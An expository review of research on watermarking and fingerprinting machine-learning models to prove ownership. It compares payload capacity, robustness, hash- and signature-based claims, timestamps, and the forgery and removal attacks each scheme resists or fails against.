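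Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, suggest that a lab write 128 bits into the weights on each of its servers to record the time and place, so that a stolen copy reveals where the theft happened. They spread the mark over randomly chosen weights in a single layer, which took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor. After further training on 1.2 million tokens (word fragments), fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the whole payload, which the researchers attribute to the low error rate.

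The code Brown and colleagues use, BCH(511,447), does not necessarily correct a 3% error rate. It turns 447 message bits into 511. Codes of this family and length need about nine redundant bits for each error they repair, so 64 redundant bits repair seven errors, or 1.4% of 511. An error rate of 3% would mean 15 errors. However, the payload fills only 128 of the 447 message positions. If the lab leaves out the unused positions, it embeds 192 bits, and seven errors are 3.6% of that total, which is enough. The decoder succeeded in the reported runs, but how much more damage the mark could survive depends on which version the lab uses. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal.

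### What recent schemes carry

*SEAL*, which is unrelated to the adapter passport of the same name, has the largest payload among recent schemes for language models. It stores one bit in each of many facts that the model has already learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. For each fact, the owner draws two secret directions at right angles, one for 0 and one for 1. The owner then edits the weights so that the model's internal representation of "Paris" leans towards the direction for the chosen bit, while the model still answers "France". Anyone with the weights and the secret directions can check which way each representation leans.

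The lean also slightly changes the scores, called logits, that the model gives to possible next words. Before release, the owner records how each direction affects the scores of certain words, and later looks for the same pattern in the disputed model. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) blurs the pattern, so the owner also asks the model unrelated reference questions to estimate how far the scores have drifted, then corrects for the drift. On five models with seven or eight billion parameters, this correction reduced the share of wrong bits from 4.7–15.6% to at most 1.6%. After fine-tuning, the owner could recover a 1,024-bit payload from the logits with three errors. The method works only if the service returns logits, and a rival can switch them off.

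The paper plays down how much this capacity affects the model's performance. Scores on 15 benchmarks shifted by an average of 0.022 with 64 bits and 0.058 with 512 bits. The scores appear to run from 0 to 1, so a shift of 0.058 is almost six percentage points. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, the shift with 512 bits was almost ten points.

*SEAL* recommends accepting only an exact match. With 64 bits, the probability of a chance match is then 2<sup>−64</sup>. But three of the five models returned one wrong bit after fine-tuning, even with the correction, so this rule would have rejected the true owner. Allowing one wrong bit raises the probability only to about 2<sup>−58</sup>. These figures also apply only if the claimant fixed the directions before seeing the model.

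LineageMark stores its bits directly in a model's weights, so the judge needs the weights to read them. It is designed to let several developers who adapt a model in turn each leave a mark. For each bit, a hash of the developer's key picks a group of weights and gives each weight a plus or minus sign. The sign of the resulting sum gives the bit, as in Uchida's scheme. To embed a bit, the developer adjusts the weights until the sum is at least 0.5 on the correct side of zero. If the sum is −0.3 and the bit should be 1, the sum has to rise by 0.8, so with 100 adjustable weights each one moves by 0.008. The scheme repeats each bit in several weight matrices and takes a vote in which larger sums count for more.

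Zhang and colleagues read back every bit of a 512-bit payload and, in a separate test, every bit of twelve developers' marks. The tests do not show that a model can hold twelve 512-bit payloads at once. The models were also small, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and all came from the OPT family. On the smallest model, average accuracy on three general benchmarks fell only from 47.5% to 47.3% after three rounds of fine-tuning and four marks.

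Some methods can carry far fewer bits. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, look for directions in the model's internal representation that strongly affect its output but change little when someone compresses the model. They rank directions by the ratio of these two quantities and use those in the middle range, since altering the most sensitive ones would damage the model. They train the model so that its representations of some secret inputs fall on a chosen side of each key direction, which gives one bit per direction.

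The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed nearly constant for payloads of up to 16 bits. At 32 and 64 bits it rose above 150, and accuracy fell sharply. The bits were still readable, and another test on Llama-2-7B recovered 32-bit and 64-bit payloads without error, so the limit is damage to the model rather than difficulty reading the mark. The number of dimensions also sets a limit, because the key directions must be at right angles to one another and a 16-dimensional space has room for only 16 of them. Sixteen dimensions worked best for Llama-2-7B and 64 for Mistral-7B.

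*PathMark* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the watermark in the router of a mixture-of-experts model. Many large language models use this design, in which the router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Gao and colleagues train the router so that, when the input begins with a secret trigger phrase, every token goes to preset experts in the last six layers. The choice of experts is the payload. With 60 experts per layer divided into 30 pairs, there are 30<sup>6</sup> (729 million) possible paths, which is 29.4 bits. Gao and colleagues calculated this capacity from the number of paths and did not read a message of that length back from a model.

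More bits require more marked layers or more triggers, and both have side effects. On a model spread over eight graphics processors, inputs with the trigger took 8.0% longer with four marked layers and 19.1% longer with twelve, because the preset experts had to handle all the tokens. Gao and colleagues suggest using this delay as evidence when the judge cannot see the weights. When they put 16 marks in the same six layers, each mark still worked at least 89% of the time, but the rate of one mark setting off another's test rose from 2% to 26%. They recommend no more than five to eight marks, which kept this rate below 8%. Even 8% is high if each mark identifies a different customer.

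### Marking many copies

A lab that sells thousands of copies cannot retrain the model for each customer. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trains it once, in two versions. Both have an adapter with many parallel branches, and in the marked version each branch responds to its own trigger. The lab assembles a customer's copy by choosing, for each bit, the marked branch for a 1 or the clean branch for a 0. With 28 branches, the 2<sup>28</sup> combinations are enough for 268 million customers. The lab can identify a leaked copy without its weights by testing which of the 28 triggers work.

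Fine-tuning is much more likely to disable a trigger than to create one, so most errors in such a payload turn a 1 into a 0. If one customer's copy carries 1011 and another's carries 1001, losing a single trigger in the first copy makes it look like the second customer's. The lab can prevent this by assigning only payloads that differ in several bits. The Golay code, for example, uses 24 bits to distinguish 4,096 customers and corrects any three errors. The lab can therefore safely tell thousands of customers apart, not hundreds of millions. It also has to leave the all-zero payload unused, because an unmarked model will normally return it.

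Customers can also pool their copies. Any difference between two copies may reveal part of the mark, and averaging the copies may erase it. In *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add noise to the unmarked positions so that a difference no longer reveals the mark. They give each customer a separate key instead of a payload, and the judge checks 50 places in the weights for each key. A place counts if the customer's key scores better there than most random keys do. At the loosest settings they list, each place counts by luck with probability 0.3, and the judge requires 30 of the 50. If the places are independent, an unrelated key passes about once in 94,000 tries. That rate is acceptable for a few hundred customers but too high to withstand a key search.

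### What changes to the model do to the mark

The papers on four of these schemes test whether the marks can still be read after changes a thief might make to the model. The table gives the lowest recovery reported for each scheme after each change. The *SEAL* figures are averages over several models. The PathMark figures are the share of checks in which the trigger worked, not the share of correct bits. A dash means that the paper reports no figure.

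| Change to the model | *SEAL* | LineageMark | Ding and colleagues | PathMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 98.8% | 100% | 87.5% | – |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 98.5% | 100% at ordinary settings, 78% at the harshest | – | about 95% |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 99.6% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | – | above 90% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Pruning | – | 100% with 40% of weights removed, 84% with 60% | 87.5% | about 90% with 25% of neurons removed |
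| Merging with another model | 95.9% | – | – | – |

A high percentage of correct bits can be weak evidence when the payload is short. The accuracies that Ding and colleagues report change in steps of one eighth, which implies payloads of eight bits. An accuracy of 87.5% therefore means one wrong bit, and an unmarked model would match at least seven bits by chance about one time in 28. The worst merging result for *SEAL* is about ten or eleven errors in 256 bits, which would essentially never happen by chance.

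Some of the tests are also milder than their names suggest. In the merging test, *SEAL* combined 70% of the marked model with 30% of a fine-tuned copy of the same model, whereas a thief might merge it with an unrelated, unmarked model. In the standard fine-tuning tests, the attacker changed only layers 5 to 10, although an attacker who knew the marked layers and retrained them did little better in a further test. The owner's choice of layers made a much bigger difference. With the mark only in layer 5, 48% of the bits read through the logits were wrong after fine-tuning, about what guessing would give. Spreading the mark over layers 5, 15 and 30 reduced this to 1.6%.

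Papers use "distillation" to describe very different tests. If a thief distils a model into a new one, none of the marked weights survive. *SEAL* instead uses the marked model as the student and trains it further on another model's answers, which is closer to fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues allow only distillation that preserves the model's internal representations, and state that their guarantees do not extend to a student that can rearrange them freely. Even then, they recovered only five of eight bits from Llama-3-8B, and more than a third of unmarked models would match at least that many by chance. Gao and colleagues exclude distillation altogether because it does not reuse the parameters. None of these results gives a lab reason to expect that its payload will appear in a rival's model trained only on its model's answers. A mark in the training data is more likely to survive this kind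 of copying, but how many bits it can carry is a separate question.

A thief can use attacks that a scheme's designers did not try, as Chen and colleagues did against passports, so the designers' own robustness tests set only a lower bound on the threat. Results also depend on who does the testing. Guo and colleagues list an earlier scheme, EmMark, as resistant to fine-tuning. But when Zhang and colleagues embedded an EmMark payload in the smallest OPT model and fine-tuned the model once on medical text, they recovered 43.75% of the bits, fewer than the 50% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues list their own scheme as resistant to all seven attacks they consider, while *SEAL* marks it as not robust in a comparison but does not include it in the experiments. All these groups were promoting a rival scheme, so none of their verdicts is conclusive.

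An owner can allow for untried attacks by embedding more bits than the known attacks require. The harshest fine-tuning in the table left 22% of the LineageMark bits wrong. By the entropy formula, a payload of about 530 bits could have that share wrong and still keep the chance of an accidental match below 2<sup>−128</sup>, and a 1,024-bit payload could have 29% wrong. For a 32-bit payload with 22% of its bits wrong, the chance of an accidental match is about 1 in 950.

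## How do hashes and signatures tie a watermark to its owner?

A rival can forge a claim in Uchida's scheme by choosing a message and then solving for a key that extracts it from the weights. A judge can block this by accepting a message only if it is the hash of the key. The rival can still adjust one row of the key to correct one bit, but that changes the hash, and about half of the extracted bits will not match the new hash. The rival can then only try keys until the extracted bits match the key's hash.

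### A payload that is the hash of the key

Yao and colleagues apply this idea in NeuralMark. The owner draws a key matrix *K* from a normal distribution, with one row for each payload bit, and computes the payload *b* = *H*(*K*). *H* is SHAKE-256, a standard hash function that can produce an output of any length, and the payload is normally 256 bits long. The owner can also hash text along with the key, such as a company name or licence number, though the experiments leave this out.

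The payload also selects the weights that carry the mark. The owner lists the weights of one layer, repeats the payload beneath them to the end of the list, and keeps only the weights above a 1. With 16 weights and the payload 1010, this leaves weights 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15. A second round on the shorter list leaves 1, 5, 9 and 13. A thief with the payload 0110 would end up with weights 3, 6, 11 and 14 after the same two rounds, so the two marks would share no weights.

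The owner normally filters the weights four times, which leaves about a sixteenth of them, and averages neighbouring weights into a short list *v*. As in Uchida's scheme, the owner then trains the model with an extra loss term that shrinks as the signs of *K* times *v* come to match *b*.

In a dispute, the claimant hands over *K*. The judge filters and averages the accused model's weights in the same way, multiplies the result by *K*, and accepts the claim if two conditions hold:

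1. The payload is the hash of the key.
2. At least 88.29% of the 256 bits match.

The threshold allows 29 errors, so an unrelated key has about a 2<sup>−129</sup> chance of passing. In a longer version of the paper, Yao and colleagues set the threshold at 88.28%, which allows one error too many to meet their target of 2<sup>−128</sup>.

The payload must do the filtering, because a claimant who could pick the weights freely and call the selection a secret could forge a watermark. Yao and colleagues show that a forger could take the 256 × 256 identity matrix as its key, hash it, and look for 256 weights with the right signs, positive for each 1 and negative for each 0. Multiplying by the identity matrix changes nothing, so the judge would read exactly the payload the forger needs, and both conditions would hold. The judge must therefore also fix the layer, the number of rounds and the way of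 averaging. A choice among a few layers only multiplies the forger's tries by a small number, but a free choice of individual weights defeats the scheme.

Yao and colleagues tried to forge ownership claims on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For Uchida's scheme and a later one, VoteMark, they fixed a counterfeit message and optimised a key for it, and the forged keys matched 100% of the bits. For NeuralMark they tried ten random forgeries, which matched 48.56% of the bits on CIFAR-10 and 49.41% on CIFAR-100, about the 50% expected by chance. Ten random guesses were very unlikely to do better, so the case for NeuralMark depends on the argument about the hash.

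That argument has a gap because it treats each payload bit as independent of the bit read from the model, even though the payload also determines which weights the judge reads. A forger could try to design a key that recovers the payload from the weights that the payload selected. For a key drawn at random, each bit still matches with probability one half, but the proof does not cover a key designed for this purpose. Four rounds of filtering scramble the weights thoroughly and may make such a key impractical. The judge could remove the doubt by requiring every claimant to generate *K* from a short seed with a public pseudorandom generator, so that nobody could design the entries. Such a generator is a program that expands a seed into numbers that look random.

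NeuralMark has little effect on accuracy or training time. It reduced accuracy by at most 1.26 percentage points across nine image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. On ResNet-18, it lengthened each pass through the training data from 23.6 to 25.2 seconds, and payloads of up to 2,048 bits were recovered without error.

### Training a second mark over the first

A thief who cannot solve for a key can still try an overwriting attack. The thief draws a new key, computes its payload as the scheme requires, and trains the stolen model to carry that payload, hoping to erase the owner's. The hash does not prevent this, so NeuralMark relies on the filter. Without the owner's key, the thief mostly changes weights that the owner does not use.

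Yao and colleagues gave the thief the original training data and told it which layer held the mark. The thief retrained a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while embedding its own payload up to 1,000 times as strongly as the owner had. At the highest strength, the judge could still read all of the owner's bits, and the model's accuracy was 93.09%. The same attack reduced the share of readable bits to 53.90% for Uchida's scheme, 59.37% for VoteMark and 49.60% for GreedyMark.

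The owner's mark did give way when the thief raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights:

| Learning rate | Owner's bits read correctly | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 93.65% |
| 0.005 | 99.60% | 91.76% |
| 0.01 | 92.18% | 91.58% |
| 0.1 | 50.78% | 75.20% |
| 1 | 44.53% | 10.00% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the attack fails because the model is ruined by the time the mark disappears. But they report no results between the rates 0.01 and 0.1, where the share of preserved bits falls below the 88.29% threshold. At 0.01, the model had lost two points of accuracy, and the mark still had about ten more correct bits than the threshold required. A thief might be able to erase the mark by giving up a few more points of accuracy. Extra filtering does not reliably help the owner. At a rate of 0.01, six rounds preserved 94.92% of the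 bits but eight preserved only 89.84%, because each round leaves fewer weights to average.

The thief's mark could be read without error in every run. So when the defence works, the model carries two valid marks, and the judge still has to find out who marked it first.

### A payload that is the hash of public keys

The owner of a model watermarked with NeuralMark has to disclose the key to prove a claim, and anyone who sees the key learns which weights to attack. *FedSOV* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a secret that the owner never has to disclose. It is designed for federated learning, in which many organisations, called clients, train one model together without pooling their data. Each client generates a private key and a public key for digital signatures. A server combines all the public keys into one list and hashes it, and the clients train the hash into the model's normalisation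 layers as the payload.

If a copy turns up elsewhere, the judge proceeds as follows:

1. It obtains the list of public keys from the server, hashes it, and compares the hash with the payload in the disputed model.
2. It sends the client that claims ownership a random message.
3. The client signs the message with its private key, and the judge checks the signature against the public key on the list.

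The judge picks a new message each time, so nobody can reuse a signature from an earlier dispute. Signing takes about 11 milliseconds and checking about 40.

The hash also keeps FedSOV's payload the same length for any number of clients. In an earlier scheme, FedIPR, each client embedded its own 100 bits, and as the number of clients grew, the share of bits read correctly fell towards the 50% expected from guessing. In FedSOV, that share stayed above 99%. The watermark reduced the model's accuracy by less than two points.

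In FedSOV, the judge reads the payload with a public matrix that is the same for everyone, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a standards institute publish it. A forger therefore has no secret matrix to solve for, but every thief knows where the mark is and how to read it. Yang and colleagues tested whether adding random noise to the marked weights could remove the mark. Noise strong enough to leave too few readable bits for a claim also lowered accuracy by at least 14 points on ResNet-18 and 23 on DistilBERT, a small language model. They did not test training a different payload into the same weights, though this kind of attack erased Uchida's mark in the NeuralMark experiments.

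Allowing errors also gives the forger an opening that a plain count of accidental matches misses. Suppose the judge allows *t* wrong bits. A forger who holds the weights can generate key pairs until the hash of one public key differs from the owner's payload in only 2*t* bits. It then flips half of those bits in the model, which leaves the payload *t* bits away from both hashes, and both claims pass. Yang and colleagues therefore require that a hash within 2*t* bits of the payload be practically impossible to find:

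*P* ≤ *kq* × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, 2*t*)] / 2<sup>*n*</sup>,

where *n* is the payload length, *k* is the number of hashes the forger computes and *q* is the number of marked models it has stolen. With 2,048 bits, the judge can accept any model in which about 82.2% of the bits match, and one attempt succeeds with a chance of about 2<sup>−128</sup>. After 2<sup>60</sup> attempts on one model, the chance is still only about 2<sup>−68</sup>. With a 256-bit payload, the same rule would allow 14 errors instead of 29.

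The lab could instead sign a statement of ownership and embed the signature itself. A signature in Ed25519, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme, has 512 bits and would fit in many models. A signature in ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, has 19,360 bits. One wrong bit makes either signature invalid, so the lab would have to add an error-correcting code. At a 3% bit error rate, even the best possible code would lengthen the ML-DSA-44 signature to about 24,000 bits. A hash of the public key is 256 or 2,048 bits long under any signature scheme. It also tolerates damage, because the claimant supplies the exact public key separately and the judge only compares its hash with the damaged copy in the model.

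### A payload that is the hash of a name

*HDMark* (Poursiami, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) hashes a string that names the owner, the licensee and the model. It protects hyperdimensional classifiers, which are simple models for small devices. Each stores one vector of 10,000 numbers per class and assigns an input to the class with the most similar vector.

The hash of the name gives a 64-bit payload. A pseudorandom generator seeded with a secret key produces one vector of random plus and minus signs for each bit. The owner reverses the vectors for bits that are 0, sums all the vectors, then adds a scaled-down copy of the sum to half of the class vectors and subtracts it from the other half. To read the payload, the judge subtracts one half of the class vectors from the other, which cancels what they have in common, and compares the result with each random vector. Embedding the mark requires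 no training. Across four datasets and three ways of building the classifier, accuracy changed by at most 0.05 points and the judge recovered between 86% and 99% of the bits.

The judge accepts a claim if at least 45 of the 64 bits match, which happens by chance 0.078% of the time. Poursiami and colleagues tried 60,000 wrong keys on marked models, and 0.07% passed.

So a forger needs only about 1,300 tries to pass the threshold. The generator stops the forger from solving for the random vectors, and the hash stops the forger from choosing the payload bit by bit, but neither limits how many keys and names the forger can try. Testing a key takes 640,000 multiplications. A graphics processor that does ten trillion a second could test 15 million keys per second, so even a stricter threshold of 51 bits, which one key in a million passes, would take less than a tenth of a second to pass. Poursiami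 and colleagues therefore require the owner to commit to the key and the name before releasing the model, since the evidence would be worth very little otherwise.

The mark is hard to remove. A thief who embedded a second mark had to make it more than 20 times as strong as the owner's before the first became unreadable, and by then two of the three kinds of classifier had lost 16 to 19 points of accuracy. An easier attack is to shuffle the 10,000 positions in the same way throughout the model, which leaves the predictions identical but means the judge reads only noise. Poursiami and colleagues undo the shuffle by feeding the same inputs to the original and the suspect model and matching up the positions that respond alike. This restored verification in 100%, 95% and 79% of trials for the three kinds of classifier, but the judge needs the part of the model that encodes inputs as well as the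 class vectors.

### Hashed answers for a model behind an interface

NeuralMark, FedSOV and HDMark all require access to the model's weights. If the rival only sells access to a chatbot, the lab can use trigger questions and choose their answers with a hash. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) propose this method in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*. They call the result a fingerprint, but it is a watermark trained into the model, with the questions as the key and the answers as the payload.

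The owner writes ten questions, which can be random tokens or unusual plain English, and a list of 256 short answers such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question, the owner hashes that question together with all ten questions and the answer list. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, selects the answer. Changing one word in one question therefore changes all ten hashes, so every answer is selected again. The owner then trains the model to give these answers.

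A thief can add a system prompt to its chatbot, such as an instruction to answer like a pirate. In early tests this suppressed the hashed answers on every model, so Russinovich and colleagues trained the models on the questions under many different system prompts. The models then gave the right answer with a probability above 99% for random questions and 82.8% on average for plain-English ones. Rewording every output with a second model did more damage, leaving two of ten answers correct.

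Two are enough, because the judge accepts a claim if at least two of the ten replies begin with the right answer. If an unmarked model gives any one answer by chance with probability *p*, it passes with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> − 10*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>9</sup>.

Russinovich and colleagues found that unmarked models gave the right answer less than once in 1,000 times. Setting *p* to that limit, 0.001, gives *P* = 4.48 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

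That is the error rate for an honest claimant. A forger can raise *p* by asking the rival's chatbot ten questions and writing an answer list that includes the opening of each reply. The hash still determines the answers, but each now has a 1 in 256 chance of being right, and *P* rises to about 1 in 1,500. If the list fails, the forger swaps two entries, which changes every hash, and computes again without another query to the chatbot. On average this takes about 15,000 hashes, which a laptop computes in well under a second.

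A forger needs to guess only two of the ten answers. Russinovich and colleagues instead use the chance of guessing all ten, which is 1/256<sup>10</sup>, or 2<sup>−80</sup>, to argue that nobody can feasibly forge a claim without fine-tuning the model. The hash makes the outcome of each attempt unpredictable, but it doesn't make success rarer than the judge's threshold implies or limit the number of attempts.

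A stricter threshold would help far more. Suppose the owner embeds 100 questions and the judge requires 26 correct answers. If no answer on the list is the beginning of another, a reply can match at most one of the 256, so each question has at most a 1 in 256 chance of matching, whatever the model says. The chance of 26 matches is then below 2<sup>−128</sup>, and the judge does not need to measure how unmarked models behave. Russinovich and colleagues trained 100 questions into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the largest loss on four benchmarks was 3.6%. Even if a thief's rewording left only 20 correct answers, the chance of getting that many by luck would be about 2<sup>−91</sup>.

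### Queries that the judge chooses

A claimant who supplies the questions can search for ones that favor the claim. A thief who runs the chatbot sees the questions as soon as the judge asks them, and can block them or pass them to other thieves, who train their copies to forget the answers. In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) do not let the claimant choose the questions.

A registration authority draws a random 128-bit key and uses it to set the weights of a small encoder, a network that turns a passage of text into a string of meaningless characters. The authority also picks the passages, which come from news articles in the main experiments. The owner trains its language model to turn the encoded passages back into the originals, with an error-correcting code to repair altered replies. In each dispute, the judge picks a different passage, encodes it, sends the encoded version to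 the rival's chatbot and measures how closely the reply resembles the original.

A claimant in this scheme can search for a convenient key only by registering repeatedly until it receives one. The authority would have to limit or record registrations to prevent this. Xiong and colleagues also forbid the owner to train the encoder, because a trained encoder could learn a code that any language model can decode, and the test would then make every model look stolen.

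In the experiments, 100 passages clearly separated marked models from unmarked ones. On eleven models, guessed keys never triggered the mark, even when they were almost identical to the real key. Training a model to forget one disclosed passage erased the marks of two earlier schemes but not the mark of this scheme. Most models lost one to three points on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, but Mistral-7B fell from 64% to 55%.

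The judge decides by a similarity score, with a threshold set from measurements on known models, so the 128-bit key does not give the evidence a 2<sup>−128</sup> chance of error. No formula gives the chance that an unmarked model will pass. Such a model seems very unlikely to turn gibberish into a particular news story, but the support for this is experimental. The proof that a few passages reveal nothing useful assumes a linear encoder, and anyone with enough inputs and outputs of a linear map can work out the map, so the judge must reveal few passages. Everyone must also trust the authority, which knows every key.

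### What the judge has to take for granted

The table shows how many attempts a forger needs on average at each paper's proposed threshold, if nobody has committed to anything in advance.

| Scheme | Source of the payload or answers | Access | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralMark | Hash of the key matrix | Weights | 2<sup>129</sup> |
| FedSOV, 2,048 bits | Hash of public keys | Weights | 2<sup>128</sup> |
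| HDMark | Hash of a name | Weights | 1,300 |
| Chain & Hash | Hash of questions and answer list | Queries | 1,500 |
| iSeal | Passages picked by an authority | Queries | No search without the authority's help |

The figures assume that hash outputs behave like fair coin tosses. Cryptographers make the same assumption elsewhere, and no known pattern in SHA-256 or SHAKE-256 would help a forger here. The difference between 2<sup>129</sup> and 1,300 attempts comes entirely from the payload's length and how many errors the judge tolerates.

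The figures also hold only if the judge fixes everything the hash does not cover. That includes the layer, filtering and averaging in NeuralMark, the public matrix and the location of the mark in FedSOV, and the answer list and number of questions in Chain & Hash. A claimant who can choose any of these after seeing the model gets extra attempts at a forgery and can sometimes forge a claim outright.

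If NeuralMark's key leaks, a thief can find the marked weights and also claim the key as their own, because a hash of random numbers doesn't identify anyone. Hashing the owner's name along with the key prevents the false claim, because the same key with another name gives a different payload. In FedSOV, anyone who steals a single client's private key can pass as an owner. A dishonest server could do the same by adding its own public key to the list, but Yang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the server follows the rules.

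FedSOV also assumes that nobody can forge a signature. Its signatures rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. An obvious replacement is ML-DSA, which relies on problems about geometric grids called lattices. In late November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of these problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks on ML-DSA, but expected it to improve. A practical break would look more like the one described in *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). In July 2026 an Anthropic model took a few hours to recover working signing keys from two public keys of HAWK, a scheme that nobody had deployed and that was only a candidate to become a standard of the US agency NIST. If the scheme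 behind a watermark were broken this way, anyone could take the lab's public key from an old case file, derive a signing key and pass the judge's test in the lab's name. The lab could not replace the hash in copies it had already released. The hash would still show that the model carries the lab's public key, provided that an outside record shows whose key it was, but a new signature would no longer prove that the lab had signed. NeuralMark, HDMark and Chain & Hash use no signatures, so such a break would not affect them.

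## What does a timestamp settle, and which false claims survive it?

A forger who solves for a key in Uchida's scheme, or tries about a thousand keys against HDMark, needs the finished model first. If the lab can prove it fixed its own key before outsiders had the model, a judge can use the dates to tell the lab from the forger. But a dishonest claimant can also prepare evidence before the rival's model exists and date it truthfully.

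### What the lab commits to

*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail. It watermarks spiking neural networks, in which each neuron adds up its inputs over time and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The owner trains the model so that, on one secret input, 64 chosen neurons are above or below their thresholds, which gives a 64-bit payload. The judge accepts a claim if at least 51 bits match. By the formula for accidental matches, about one random key in 1.1 million passes.

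As in Uchida's scheme, a claimant who can inspect the model can instead fit a key to it, here by picking neurons that are already on the right side of their thresholds. Riaño and colleagues therefore require the owner to compute a commitment before releasing the model:

*c* = *H*(*K*, owner, release, *H*(*M*)).

*H* is the hash function SHA-256, *M* is the marked model's file, and *K* is the key, which consists of the secret input, the chosen neurons and the payload. For a trigger watermark, *K* would contain the triggers and their preset answers. The owner sends *c* to an outside timestamp service.

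As with NeuralMark, including the owner's name in the hash stops anyone who sees *K* in a dispute from claiming it as their own. The hash of the model fixes which file the lab says the rival copied. The rival's file can have a different hash, since a thief usually alters the copy. Riaño and colleagues also record the length of each item, because otherwise owner "Ann" with release "a2" would give the same hash as owner "Anna" with release "2". The key contains at least 128 random bits, so nobody can work it out from *c* by guessing.

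### Comparing dates

Suppose the lab commits on 1 March and releases the model on 10 March. A rival who solves for a key cannot start before 10 March, so its commitment will have a later date. The judge asks both sides to open their commitments, recomputes the hashes, and finds that the lab's commitment is older.

The timestamps also settle the case that NeuralMark left open, in which a thief trains a valid mark of their own into a stolen copy. The judge can read both marks from the copy, but the lab timestamped its mark in March and the thief did so in June.

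Guo and colleagues propose to settle ownership disputes without dates by asking each side for an unmarked original, which a thief who has only the marked copy cannot produce. But this requires the owner to reveal their own unmarked original. Riaño and colleagues want the owner to keep that file secret, because anyone who compares it with the released model can look for the changes made by embedding the watermark. With a timestamp, the owner can keep the file secret.

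A later date does not always mean theft, because a licensee may fine-tune the lab's model and add its own mark with the lab's permission. Xiong and colleagues argue that the licensee can then claim its variant but not the base model, whose mark remains in the variant. The judge should read the dates as the order in which people worked on the model.

A false claim can succeed under this procedure when the accused has no timestamp. Liu and colleagues compare the claimant's date with the accused's only if the accused has one, and in 2023 they knew of no existing model that did. A claimant could therefore query a rival's chatbot, build triggers to suit it, register them and pass. The judge can prevent this by using the rival model's release date, as Riaño and colleagues do. But a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without telling anyone, so the release date may be hard to establish.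 A developer who fears false claims should therefore timestamp a hash of every model it puts into service, even if it never marks any of them.

### Evidence older than the model it accuses

Liu and colleagues showed that a claimant can follow all these rules and still win against an innocent developer. They define an ownership claim as four items: a set of inputs **x**, the answers **y** that a stolen model should give, any auxiliary information, and a timestamped commitment. The commitment covers the other three items, the claimant's identity and the claimant's own model *F*<sub>A</sub>. The answers have to be wrong ones, since any good model would give the right ones. The judge accepts the claim if it passes four checks:

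1. *F*<sub>A</sub> gives the listed answers to more than a share *T* of the inputs.
2. The accused's model *F*<sub>S</sub> does the same.
3. The commitment matches the claimant, the model, the inputs and the answers.
4. The commitment is older than the accused's, if the accused has one.

Liu and colleagues found that 16 published schemes fit this description, 11 watermarks and 5 fingerprints. Most did not mention timestamps, so Liu and colleagues added them to make their own attack harder.

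The attack uses adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make a model misclassify them. These often transfer, meaning that a picture made to fool one model also fools others that different people trained for the same task. The dishonest claimant proceeds as follows:

1. It trains its own model and several helper models on data similar to the rival's.
2. It adjusts 100 pictures until these models misclassify them, without changing any pixel by more than 16 brightness levels.
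3. It commits to the pictures, the wrong answers and its own model, and has the commitment timestamped.
4. It waits for someone to release a model for the same task.

Liu and colleagues used ten helper models on CIFAR-10. Training them and adjusting the pictures takes a little over three hours on one graphics processor, and the claimant can use the same pictures against every later model.

They tested the attack on six of the 16 schemes, including dataset inference and Adi's watermark with abstract pictures. The other four were EWE, the blind watermark, DAWN, and the fingerprint by Lukas and colleagues. EWE ties its triggers to features of ordinary pictures, so that a thief cannot remove them without losing accuracy. The blind watermark hides its triggers with a secret encoder. DAWN gives wrong answers to a few customer queries, and a model trained on the answers learns them. The fingerprint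 consists of adversarial examples meant to fool copies but not independent models.

The table shows the hardest case for the claimant, where the two models had different architectures and different training pictures. The ImageNet tests used ten of the dataset's classes. The average threshold is the mean score of independent models and known copies, and the strict threshold is the lowest score among known copies. All figures are percentages of the 100 pictures.

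| Scheme | CIFAR-10: average threshold | Strict threshold | False claim | ImageNet: average threshold | Strict threshold | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 | 23.5 | 32.0 | 72.6 |
| EWE | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 63.0 | 87.6 |
| Blind watermark | 61.5 | 100 | 94.3 | 65.0 | 100 | 72.6 |
| DAWN | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 42.5 | 82.0 | 87.6 |
| Lukas | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 | 30.0 | 46.0 | 72.6 |

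Every false claim passed the average threshold, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible choice. Dataset inference, which gives a single score for the whole set, also failed on both datasets.

The strict threshold stopped the false claim against the blind watermark on both datasets and against DAWN on CIFAR-10. But the threshold for the blind watermark was 100%, so a thief could escape by changing one answer in a hundred. DAWN's protection on CIFAR-10 disappeared when the two models had the same architecture or training images.

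The claimant does not need a good model. On CIFAR-10, a claimant whose model was only 75.0% accurate could beat the average threshold of every scheme against a rival whose model was 86.3% accurate.

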